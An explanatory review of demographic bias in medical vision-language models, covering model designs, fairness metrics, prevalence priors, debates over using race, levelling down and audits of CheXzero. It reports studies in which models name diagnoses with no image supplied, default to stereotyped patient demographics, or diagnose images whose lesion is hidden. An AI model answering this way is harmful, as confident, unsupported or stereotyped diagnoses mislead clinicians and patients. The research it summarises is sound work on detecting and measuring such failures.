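# Demographic bias and stereotyping in medical vision-language models, and how they are measured

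## What medical vision-language models are and how bias in them is described

Medical vision-language models are AI systems that process medical images together with text. They take an image such as a chest X-ray, a skin photograph or an eye scan and return a diagnosis, a report or advice. Demographic bias refers to several problems that arise when this output varies with the patient's race, sex, age, skin tone or language. Some of the variation is medically sound, because many diseases occur at different rates in different populations, but some of it is error or stereotype.

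A small experiment by Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, shows that differences in a model's diagnoses between demographic groups need not come from an image. Vohra asked GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, for a final diagnosis on a chest X-ray but attached no X-ray, and changed only the sentence in which the patient describes himself. For a 32-year-old white man, the most frequent answer was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), in 54 of 100 runs. For a 32-year-old Black man, it was sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs), in 77 of 100.

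Sarcoidosis is more common among Black adults in the United States, so this is not necessarily a stereotype. A doctor who had to guess without any evidence from the patient might also favor that diagnosis. The prevalence prior is the probability of a disease before anyone considers the patient's own evidence. Vohra points out that an accurate prior and a bias absorbed from training data would produce the same answers in this test. Naming any disease without an image is a mistake in either case. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing how the models work and being careful about what "bias" refers to.

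### Dual encoders

Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, divide the models into two broad designs: dual encoders, which match images with texts, and generative models, which generate text. Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, list further variants, such as networks that process image and text jointly from the start, but most of the systems that recur in research on bias are dual encoders or generative models.

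A dual encoder has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. The cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how well the image and text match. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP was a simplified version of ConVIRT, an earlier method for medical images and reports.

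Contrastive training gives the vectors their meaning. At each step, the training program draws a batch of N images with their N texts and computes the similarity of every image to every text. These combinations include N true pairs and N² − N mismatches, so a batch of 64 has 64 true pairs and 4,032 mismatches. The program then adjusts both networks to make the true pairs more similar and the mismatches less similar.

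CheXzero is the dual encoder that appears most often in the work on bias. To build it, Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, started from CLIP's weights and continued training on 377,110 chest X-rays, each paired with the summary section of the radiologist's report. The images did not need disease labels. Averaged over five findings, the model's performance did not differ significantly from that of three board-certified radiologists.

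CheXzero diagnoses by zero-shot classification, meaning that it compares an X-ray with short texts and needs no labelled examples of the disease. Take the prompts "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and suppose their similarities to a patient's X-ray are 0.27 and 0.25. The model multiplies both by a scaling factor that training has set. At 100, the ceiling in CLIP's training, they become 27 and 25. A softmax function then turns the two scores into a probability:

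p(pneumonia) = e²⁷ / (e²⁷ + e²⁵) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

The scaling makes the result sensitive to very small differences in similarity. If an image feature unrelated to pneumonia lowers the first similarity from 0.27 to 0.26, the probability falls to 0.73. A patient counts as ill if the probability is above a chosen cut-off. Tiu and colleagues chose a cut-off for each disease using a separate set of labelled X-rays, and applied it to all patients. With a cut-off of 0.8, that drop of 0.01 in similarity would cause an ill patient to be classified as healthy. If the feature is more common in one patient group (patients who share a recorded attribute such as sex or age band), that group will have more missed diagnoses.

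Contrastive training also has a weakness specific to medicine. Two patients with pneumonia may have nearly identical reports, yet the training rule treats the first patient's X-ray and the second patient's report as a mismatch and pushes their vectors apart. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MedCLIP*, replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a graded one. Their program extracts the medical findings attached to each image and each sentence, and the more the two lists overlap, the more similar the vectors should be. The problem remains, and *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) proposes another correction, under which any text counts as a match if the image supports the facts it asserts.

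### Generative models

A generative model uses a language model to produce free text, so images must be converted into a form that the language model can process alongside words. *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025) describes MedGemma, an open medical model that follows the design of Google's general model Gemma 3. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains how Gemma 3 processes an image. An image encoder divides a picture of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and computes a vector for each. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces them to 256. A linear projection (a single matrix multiplication) then gives each vector the same length as the language model's word vectors. The prompt combines these 256 "visual tokens" with the user's question, and the language model writes its answer from the whole sequence.

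The two designs often share an image encoder. According to *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), developers commonly take the image encoder from a contrastively trained model, discard the text encoder and connect the image encoder to a language model. The resulting generative model can therefore inherit whatever the encoder has learned about patients.

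Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-Med, an early and much-studied medical model from Microsoft, in two stages. They first trained only the projection, which connects the image encoder to the language model, on 600,000 figures and captions from biomedical articles. They then trained the projection and the language model together on conversations about some 60,000 images. GPT-4 had written those conversations without access to the images, using the captions and, in some versions, sentences from the article that mention the figure.

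Generative models can rely heavily on text even when an image is present. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared MedGemma with its own image encoder, run alone as a zero-shot classifier. Across four skin-disease datasets, the encoder alone was on average 10 percentage points more accurate. When the researchers hid the lesion in 200 images, MedGemma still offered a diagnosis for 88% of them, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. A patient's stated identity could have more influence on the answers of a model that relies this much on language, though the study did not test that directly.

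General models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude also accept medical images, and researchers test them alongside the specialist systems. Outsiders can vary the input to these models and compare the outputs, but they mostly cannot examine the internal vectors, because that requires public weights. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's architecture, training data or image encoder.

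### Where bias can enter

Mehda and colleagues organise their review by the stage at which a bias arises, reasoning that this is also where someone might remove it. Their stages are the training data, the contrastive matching of images with texts, and the model's use. The data stage can usefully be split into which patients are in the data and what their reports say.

Much of the field relies on two collections of chest X-rays. MIMIC-CXR comes from one hospital in Boston and includes the radiologists' reports. CheXpert comes from Stanford, and a program extracted most of its disease labels from reports. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, counted the images with complete demographic data by recorded race. In MIMIC-CXR, 61% of these images are of white patients, 16% of Black patients and 3% of Asian patients.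 In CheXpert the figures are 56%, 5% and 10%. Neither has more than about a hundred images of patients under 18. CheXzero, MedCLIP and MedGemma all trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the patients and reporting habits of a single hospital have shaped models of both designs.

Reports record only part of what an image shows. Tiu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on radiologists' reports cannot be expected to detect a condition the reports never mention, and that it may miss one they describe in different words from the prompt. Clinical notes also contain cues to who the patient is. For *FairEnc* (2026), a glaucoma model, a language model rewrote each note to remove or randomise those cues. According to Mehda and colleagues, training mostly on English can lead a model to represent Spanish reports very differently from English ones that describe the same disease.

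The training objective can worsen bias, because the false mismatches described above may affect some groups more than others. Mehda and colleagues argue that when developers use a language model to shorten long clinical notes, the inadequate summaries are disproportionately those of minority patients, and training then wrongly pushes these patients' images and texts apart. They cite only one study for this, so the mechanism is plausible but not established.

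Finally, the prompt can introduce bias. Users can include example images with their diagnoses, a technique called in-context learning. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) found that models pick up disease rates for each patient group from those examples. A user who happens to choose examples in which most malignant moles belong to one group can therefore change the predictions for that group without changing the model.

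These stages overlap. An imbalance in the training data may cause no visible harm until a hospital with different patients adopts the model, and testing on held-out images from the original hospital would not reveal the problem.

### The basic measures

Most measures of unequal performance start from a confusion table, which sorts patients by their true condition and by the model's output. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 patients each.

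| Group A | Actually ill | Actually healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Model output: ill | 160 | 80 |
| Model output: healthy | 40 | 720 |

| Group B | Actually ill | Actually healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Model output: ill | 70 | 90 |
| Model output: healthy | 30 | 810 |

The false-negative rate is the share of ill patients whom the model calls healthy. It is 20% in group A (40 of 200) and 30% in group B (30 of 100), and the difference of 10 percentage points is the underdiagnosis gap. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model calls ill, which is 10% in both groups. Chest X-ray studies often use the label "no finding", which reverses the two terms. A false positive for "no finding" is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy, so Yang and colleagues use the false-positive rate to measure underdiagnosis on that label.

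Three fairness criteria compare such rates. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, give the standard definitions, in which Ŷ is the model's output, Y the true condition and Z the patient group, with 1 standing for "ill":

- Demographic parity requires the same share of positive outputs in each group: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B).
- Equal opportunity requires this only among people who are ill: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B, Y = 1). This amounts to equal false-negative rates.
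- Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and equal false-positive rates as well.

The invented model fails all three criteria. It calls 24% of group A ill and 16% of group B, and it misses more of the ill patients in group B. Suppose a developer lowers group B's false-negative rate to 20% and changes nothing else. The model now satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but still violates demographic parity, because it calls only 17% of group B ill. To reach 24%, it would have to flag another 70 people in group B, at least 50 of them healthy. Demographic parity is a poor default for diagnosis because, as Lee and colleagues argue more generally, it rules out the most accurate model when the true outcome depends strongly on group membership.

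Two further measures, AUC and calibration, use the model's scores before anyone applies a cut-off. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Two groups can have equal AUCs and still differ in underdiagnosis. If every score in group B were lower by the same amount, the group's ranking and AUC would not change, but more of its ill patients would fall below a common cut-off. Some benchmarks combine overall and group AUCs into one number, the equity-scaled AUC. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual rates of disease. In every group, about 70% of the patients to whom the model gives a 70% probability of disease should have it.

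### Four things that "bias" can mean

The confusion tables show unequal accuracy, which can only be measured on real images with trustworthy diagnoses. Output is stereotyped when a patient's group membership shifts it further than the medical evidence about that patient justifies. Vohra's experiment is relevant to stereotyped output but cannot measure accuracy, because the X-ray is missing and there is no correct diagnosis to compare with the model's answer. Conversely, a model might miss more disease in women because their images are of poor quality, without responding to sex itself.

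Researchers also speak of bias when a model's internal vectors contain information from which race, sex or age can be predicted, which is more neutrally called demographic encoding. For example, Tiu and colleagues reported that a version of CheXzero trained on full reports could tell male from female patients by X-ray with an AUC of 0.936, using only prompts about the patient's sex. They presented this as a sign of the method's flexibility. Identifying a patient's sex is not a diagnostic error, and a model may contain such information without using it. According to Lee and colleagues, many studies have found that bias in internal vectors does not always reach a model's outputs, but others respond that nobody can guarantee it will not when systems are this opaque. Demographic encoding seems best treated as a reason to test the outputs.

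Lee and colleagues divide social harms into allocational harms, where a group receives fewer resources or opportunities, and representational harms, where a system portrays a group unfavourably or overlooks its needs. A missed pneumonia becomes an allocational harm if it delays treatment, which depends on who reads the model's output and what they do with it. Yang and colleagues ran their models on stored X-rays, so the missed diagnoses they counted show a risk of delayed treatment rather than actual delays.

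### What the demographic labels record

All of these measures require each patient to be assigned to a group. Yang and colleagues describe the demographic entries in their datasets as mainly self-reported or recorded by physicians, with inconsistencies that add noise. Three of the study's five datasets do not record race. Where it is recorded, race is a social category with a few permitted values. It does not measure ancestry, income or access to care, although it may correlate with all three. An average for the category "other", which covers 20% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and 28% in CheXpert, does not describe any specific population.

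Sex refers to biological and physiological characteristics, and gender to a social identity that can change over time. Most datasets offer only two values and do not reliably separate sex from gender. Yang and colleagues, for instance, used prompts about the patient's gender to analyse a field labelled sex. In datasets like these, transgender and non-binary patients cannot be identified or are recorded in the wrong category.

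Skin photographs are often labeled with a Fitzpatrick type instead of a race. Dermatologists use this six-step scale to estimate how skin responds to ultraviolet light, and Lee and colleagues report that it works less well for darker skin. Many studies merge types 1 to 3 into "lighter" and 4 to 6 into "darker", which hides differences within each group. The newer Monk scale has ten tones, spread evenly from light to dark. Neither scale records race, and two patients with the same skin type may differ in other ways that affect their care.

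## When a difference between patient groups counts as bias

When a model's output differs between patient groups, part of the difference may reflect how common the disease is in each group. Bayes' rule shows how large that part can be.

### Prevalence priors and stereotypes

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, the ratio of ill people to healthy people. A finding on an X-ray multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the finding is among ill people as among healthy people.

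Suppose a disease affects 1% of group C and 4% of group D, and a certain shadow on the X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 10 in both groups. For a patient in group C, the shadow raises the odds of disease from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of 10/109, or 9%. For a patient in group D, it raises the odds from 4:96 to 40:96, or 29%. The table also shows a much stronger finding and the case of no finding.

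| Evidence from the image | Probability in group C | Probability in group D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% |
| Likelihood ratio 10 | 9% | 29% |
| Likelihood ratio 1,000 | 91% | 98% |

Two patients with identical X-rays can have different probabilities of disease if the disease is more common in one patient's group. But if 4 in 100 patients in group D have the disease, a model that names it for every patient in that group without seeing an image is wrong 96 times in 100, even if its estimate of the prevalence is accurate. When the evidence in an image is very strong, prevalence should hardly affect the model's answer.

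Group D's odds of disease are about four times group C's in every row, and prevalence justifies that difference. If a patient's group shifts the model's odds by a factor of four, prevalence can account for the shift as a prior, but if the factor is twenty, the excess is stereotyped output. This test works only if the shadow is equally strong evidence of disease in both groups and nothing else in the patient's record already explains the difference. For example, if the disease is more common in group D only because its members are older, and the model has the patient's age, group membership should not change its answer.

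The test is harder to apply to generative models because researchers usually count how often a model names a disease and don't see the probability it assigns. These counts can exaggerate small differences between groups. Suppose sarcoidosis is slightly more likely than pneumonia in one group and slightly less likely in another. A model that always names the most likely disease will name sarcoidosis for everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

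In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) made four older text models guess a patient's sex from case descriptions that contained no clue to it. All four called every psychiatry patient female and every cardiology patient male, though the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so the result for any one specialty rests on very few cases. When the models were allowed to abstain, GPT-4o-mini always did, and the other three did in 58% to 84% of cases. Much of the apparent certainty therefore came from the forced choice. A forced answer can still do harm, because a doctor who reads a diagnosis such as "sarcoidosis" doesn't see how narrowly the model favored it over the alternative.

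### Sarcoidosis and melanoma

Sarcoidosis is a good test case because it is more common in Black Americans than in white Americans. *Sarcoidosis Epidemiology* (Hena, 2020) cites an analysis of US healthcare use that found 17.8 new cases a year per 100,000 Black people and 8.1 per 100,000 white people. Prevalence was 141.4 per 100,000 for Black people and 49.8 for white people. A model would therefore be justified in starting with a probability of sarcoidosis two to three times as high for a Black patient as for a white patient.

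Sarcoidosis is still rare in both groups. *Epidemiology, Pathogenesis, and Diagnosis of Cardiac Sarcoidosis* cites a prevalence of nearly 2% from a long-running study of Black women, one of the highest American estimates. Even at that rate, a model that diagnosed sarcoidosis in every Black woman without further evidence would be wrong about 98% of the time. People who need a chest X-ray are more likely than average to have a lung disease, so the starting probability should be higher in a hospital. But it would have to be far higher to justify diagnosing sarcoidosis in a Black man whose X-ray is missing, as in Vohra's experiment.

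Models can also exaggerate a real difference between groups. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, asked GPT-4, a model now several generations old, to write 1,000 descriptions of patients with sarcoidosis. The patient was Black in 966 of them. The United States has between four and five white residents for every Black resident, so at the prevalences Hena cites, Black patients would make up roughly 40% of all Black and white patients with the disease. A single teaching case might reasonably feature a typical patient, but students who learned from all 1,000 descriptions would hardly ever see a white one. For other conditions, GPT-4 produced a difference where none exists. According to *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, 90% of the heart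 failure patients that GPT-4 generated were men, against about 50% in reality. The later GPT-4o was only partly better across the 15 conditions tested.

Vohra notes that melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is more common in older white men, but gives no rates. Claude Opus 4.7 named melanoma in 94 of 100 runs for a 65-year-old white man who asked about a "skin mole" and attached no photograph. The exact rates hardly matter for judging this result, because it would reflect prevalence accurately only if nearly every such man's mole were a melanoma. The diagnosis also disappeared when Vohra wrote "skin lesion" instead, and knowledge of who gets melanoma should not depend on that wording.

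A model's apparent prior may be unstable. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) reports that language models predicted disease better when given patients' demographic details, which might suggest that they used real differences in risk. But one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, gave contradictory explanations when probed. In one, diabetes was more common among white Americans than other groups, and in another it was more common among Black and Hispanic Americans.

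Even a stable and accurate prior applies only to a particular place. Hena's table of published estimates includes one of 2.3 new sarcoidosis cases a year per 100,000 Afro-Caribbean people in Guadeloupe, which is lower than the rate for white Americans. The studies counted cases in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but a model that applied the American prior in Guadeloupe would probably overstate the risk several times over. Published rates also count only diagnosed cases. Hena suggests that some doctors discount Black patients' symptoms until they become severe, and that some patients delay seeking care because they expect discrimination. Both would make the recorded rate too low.

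Even when a diagnosis is more common in one group, that difference doesn't determine what care a patient should get. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, describes models that correctly associated a headache disorder with young women but sent them to the emergency room less often than men with the same symptoms, even though the disorder can cause blindness.

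### Why the measures of fairness conflict

Differences in prevalence also make it impossible to equalize every measure across groups at once. Positive predictive value, the share of patients flagged as ill who really are ill, is one of the measures that conflict. Doctors care about it because it helps them judge how seriously to take a positive result.

Let p be the prevalence in a group, FNR the false-negative rate and FPR the false-positive rate. The model correctly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of the group and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)FPR. The predictive value, PPV, is the first share divided by the sum of the two, so the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for FPR gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017) published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

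FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model finds 80% of ill patients in each of two groups and has a positive predictive value of 50% in both, meaning that half the people it flags are ill. The disease has a prevalence of 10% in the first group and 20% in the second. Among 1,000 people in the first group, the model correctly flags 80 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags 80 of the 900 who are healthy, a false-positive rate of 8.9%. Among 1,000 people in the second group, it correctly flags 160 of 200 and wrongly flags 160 of 800, a rate of 20%. Healthy people in the second group are more than twice as likely to get a false alarm, and retraining cannot change that while the prevalence, the predictive value and the share of ill patients found stay the same.

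A developer could equalize the error rates instead, but the predictive values would then differ. In the earlier invented example, groups A and B had prevalences of 20% and 10%. Lowering group B's false-negative rate to 20% gave both groups the same error rates, but a positive result was correct for 160 of 240 people in group A (67%) and only 80 of 170 in group B (47%).

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had shown that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. The tool's developer answered that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both races. Both claims were true. The identity ruled out equal results on both measures because 51% of Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

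Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version that applies to probabilities and needs no cut-off. If a model is calibrated, the probabilities it gives to a group add up to the number of ill people in the group. Write x for the average probability given to ill people and y for the average given to healthy people. Then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to

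y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in two groups, the left side is the same, so the prevalence must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x is 1 and y is 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately equal results on all three conditions require nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction. This applies to both doctors and models.

Someone therefore has to decide which equality matters most, based on which error does more harm. For a defendant, the more harmful error is a false alarm, which can lead to a harsher sentence. In diagnosis it is often a missed disease, which helps explain why so many imaging studies focus on underdiagnosis. The 10% and 20% example above reflects this priority, since it equalizes missed diagnoses and the meaning of a positive result but leaves false alarms unequal.

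The identity doesn't justify every gap. It doesn't rule out equal performance when prevalence is the same in both groups, and even when prevalence differs, a gap can still come from a badly trained model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out what to expect from the best possible model under different assumptions about why groups differ.

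In one of their cases, only the prevalence differs, as in groups C and D. If the two groups are of equal size, a model that ignores group membership starts from the average prevalence of 2.5% and gives everyone with the shadow a probability of 20%. That is too high for group C, where the correct probability is 9%, and too low for group D, where it is 29%. Its error rates are still equal across the groups, because it treats the same shadow the same way in both. A model that uses group membership gives the correct probabilities. But with a cut-off of 15%, it flags patients with the shadow only in group D and misses every ill patient with the shadow in group C, so its error rates are less equal even though its probabilities are correct.

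Even the best model can have different error rates in two patient groups. If the disease looks different in the two groups, as a rash may on light and dark skin, the best model's error rates will not generally be equal, whether or not it uses group membership. If the groups differ only in information the model already receives, such as age, knowing a patient's group does not improve its predictions, but the error rates can still differ if one group has more borderline patients.

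Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness, even with plentiful and representative data. They recommend comparing a model's performance on each group with its performance on the whole population, reweighted to match that group's mix of characteristics such as age or diagnosis. If the gap disappears, the difference in mix explains it. But this comparison can make a poor model look acceptable, because it does not always separate unavoidable errors from errors that better training would remove. Their experiments used simulations and US census data, so it is unclear how well the method works on medical images.

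### Whether a model should ignore race

Medicine's past use of race is an argument against using it in medical models, even if group membership can make their probabilities more accurate. Lung-function software compares the amount of air a patient breathes out with the amount expected of a healthy person, and for decades it used a lower expected amount for Black patients. Suppose a Black man breathes out 3.2 litres. That is 80% of an unadjusted expected amount of 4.0 litres, which might lead to further tests, but 91% of a race-adjusted 3.5 litres, which might not. Fortune (2023) reported on a study that found racial bias in such software was probably leading to fewer Black patients getting care for breathing problems.

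The deeper objection to such an adjustment is that it can hide damage. If Black patients have lower lung volumes partly because more of them have lived with polluted air or poor housing, the adjustment treats the effects of those conditions as healthy. It also assumes that "Black" describes a biologically uniform population, which is hard to believe given how much sarcoidosis rates differ between Guadeloupe and the United States. Language models may keep repeating such adjustments after medicine has begun to abandon them. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* summarizes an earlier study in which versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude that are now long out of date gave race-based answers to questions about lung capacity, skin thickness and kidney function.

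Removing race can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. Suppose doctors order a follow-up scan whenever the probability of disease reaches 25%. Patients in group D who have the shadow should get the scan, because their real probability is 29%. A model that does not use group membership estimates 20%, so they miss the scan, with no benefit to anyone in group C.

If a hospital records family history less thoroughly for Black patients, then "no family history of cancer" is weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient than for a white one, and a model needs the patient's race to allow for this. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Zink and colleagues to argue that medical models that ignore race can be worse at correcting racial disparities than models that use it.

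Wang and colleagues criticize fairness tests for language models more broadly. They reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by treating all groups alike. Their own benchmark has 16,000 questions on subjects such as law, religion and employment. The right answer distinguishes between groups in only half of the questions, so a model loses points both for ignoring real differences and for inventing them. They also separate descriptive questions, which have factual answers, from normative ones, which depend on values. This distinction is useful in medicine. Whether sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans is a descriptive question. Whether a hospital should let that fact influence who gets a scan is a normative question, and people can disagree about it even if they agree on how common the disease is.

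Their critics disagree more with their explanation of the problem than with their goal. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models often recognize differences between groups but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. Models did better on four benchmarks when asked to identify the relevant differences before deciding. Equal treatment can also distort medical facts. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it wrote about too many women and Black patients for every disease, regardless of how common the disease was in each group.

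Opponents of race-based medicine can object that race is only a stand-in for the real cause, such as an exposure or a gene. They argue that doctors should measure that cause directly and that hospitals should fill the gaps in their records. Pfohl and colleagues' analysis supports this up to a point. Once a model has all the facts through which a group difference arises, knowing the group brings no further benefit. Until then, patients are worse off if the model ignores race. But the benefit of using race depends on trustworthy outcome data. If doctors have missed a disease in Black patients for years, a model that knows the patient's race can learn to miss it more consistently.

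Deleting race from a patient's record may not produce a race-blind model. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the other inputs reveal the patient's group, the best model without the label behaves almost exactly like the best model with it. CheXzero can identify a patient's sex from an X-ray, which suggests that medical images can reveal a good deal about a patient's group.

A blanket rule banning or permitting the use of race therefore seems indefensible. Much depends on the disease, what other information the model has, and what follows from its output. An adjustment that withholds a test, as the lung software's did, should require stronger evidence than one that adds a cheap and safe test.

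### Levelling down

Suppose a developer wants to equalize underdiagnosis rates between the invented groups A and B, which have 200 and 100 ill patients. The developer could close the original model's gap in several ways.

| | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Total missed | Underdiagnosis gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 30 | 70 | 10 points |
| Improve group B only | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
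| Meet in the middle | 50 | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Worsen group A only | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0 |

The last three models are equally fair by the underdiagnosis gap, but the last one misses 20 more ill people than the original and helps nobody, which is called levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down is a common result of standard fairness methods, which force a chosen measure to be equal across groups while preserving as much overall accuracy as they can. These methods don't favour helping one group over harming the other unless the developer builds in that preference. Levelling down can also raise a composite score such as the ES-AUC.

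It is harder to judge a change that equalizes detection rates by raising group B's and lowering group A's, so that five more ill patients are found in group B and ten more are missed in group A. If a hospital has a fixed number of specialist appointments, it may be unable to find more ill patients in group B without missing more in group A, and some people would accept that exchange because group B was worse off to begin with. Mittelstadt and colleagues aim their criticism at losses that do not contribute to the other group's gain and only make the numbers match.

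They give several reasons to reject such losses. In medicine, accurate diagnosis is valuable in itself, so making it worse injures people for no purpose. Doing so also shows a lack of concern for those patients and may stigmatize the group it is meant to help. It does not improve the position of disadvantaged people, which is the aim behind equality law. It is also hard to defend under most theories of distributive justice. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, but levelling down gives the worst-off no benefit. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and levelling down brings nobody closer to that.

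A strict egalitarian could argue that equality has value even when it benefits no one, but many egalitarians consider equality only one value among several. They can regret the gap between groups A and B and still refuse to close it by missing 20 more diagnoses. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that such levelling down might sometimes be justified, but they find that researchers rarely collect the evidence about harms and benefits needed to justify it.

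Their alternative is to set a minimum standard for every group. A developer might require the model to find at least 80% of ill patients in each. Group A already meets this standard, so the developer only has to improve the model's results for group B. Ideally, the developer would make the model more accurate, but it is quicker to lower group B's cut-off, which also flags more healthy people. If group B's false-positive rate rose from 10% to 14%, the model would find 10 more ill patients and falsely flag 36 more healthy people. That is probably a good exchange if the follow-up is a second X-ray, but it may not be if the follow-up is a lung biopsy.

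## Accuracy compared across patient groups on real images

In an audit, researchers run a model on stored images of real patients with established diagnoses and compare its error rates across patient groups.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained image-only classifiers on three American collections of chest X-rays. They counted how often the classifiers gave the label "no finding" to patients whose records listed a disease. In MIMIC-CXR, one of the three collections, this error was more common for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Disease was often missed at a higher rate in patients who belonged to two of these groups than in patients who belonged to one.

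Yang and colleagues tested whether CheXzero has the same problem as those classifiers. Unlike them, it did not learn from disease labels, so in theory it has less opportunity to copy human labeling errors.

### Missed diagnoses in CheXzero

Yang and colleagues ran CheXzero on five collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection from the United States, PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam. They converted the model's scores into yes-or-no answers using the cut-off that maximized Youden's J on a validation set. Youden's J is the share of ill patients correctly classified plus the share of healthy patients correctly classified, minus one. It weights the two rates equally, even though a missed pneumonia is usually worse than a false alarm.

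Eight radiologists had annotated 666 CheXpert test images, and three of them served as the human benchmark for CheXzero. The model did about as well as the radiologists or better, with AUCs of 0.917 for enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the central part of the chest, which holds the heart), 0.938 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.919 for lung opacity. But for all three conditions, its underdiagnosis gaps were larger than the radiologists' average gaps. This was true of the gaps between women and men, old and young patients, Black and white patients, and Black women and white men. A similar comparison on VinDr, which does not record race, gave results in the same direction.

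The researchers then compared more groups using MIMIC-CXR. CheXzero labelled ill patients as healthy more often if they were women, aged 18 to 40, or Black, and more often still if they were Black women. The largest differences were by age. Among women, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher for those aged 18 to 40 than for those over 80. The groups with more missed disease had fewer healthy people flagged as ill. Yang and colleagues saw similar gaps in a second dual encoder, KAD, which is also trained on structured medical knowledge.

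Yang and colleagues used PadChest to test CheXzero on 48 unusual findings, each of which appeared in more than 100 images and was detected with an AUC of at least 0.7. The miss rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of the 48 findings, and by as much as 24.1 points for multiple nodules. The miss rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by more than 20 points for 45 findings. The model missed every tracheostomy tube in one of these age groups and none in the other, a gap of 100 points.

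Finally, they compared CheXzero with a conventional classifier trained on disease labels. The two were almost equally accurate overall on MIMIC-CXR, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.84 for "no finding". CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups on that dataset, but the conventional classifier generally had smaller gaps on the four outside collections. Learning from reports therefore does not seem to make a model reliably fairer or less fair than learning from labels.

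### How much these numbers can bear

None of the five collections is ideal for this purpose, as a comparison of the parts that Yang and colleagues used shows.

| Test images | Number | Source of the diagnoses | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 357,167 | Program that reads reports | Yes |
| NIH | 112,120 | Program that reads reports | No |
| PadChest, hand-labeled part | 39,053 | Physicians | No |
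| VinDr | 5,323 | Radiologists | No |
| CheXpert test set | 666 | Radiologists | Yes |

Only the 666 CheXpert images combine trustworthy diagnoses with recorded race, and they probably include very few images of Black women. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) lists 487 images of Black women in a CheXpert test set of 20,531, or 2.4%. The same share of 666 would be 16 images. Separate figures for race and sex give a similar estimate of 17 or 18 images, since Black patients account for 5.4% of CheXpert images and, according to *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022), 49% of Black patients' scans are of women.

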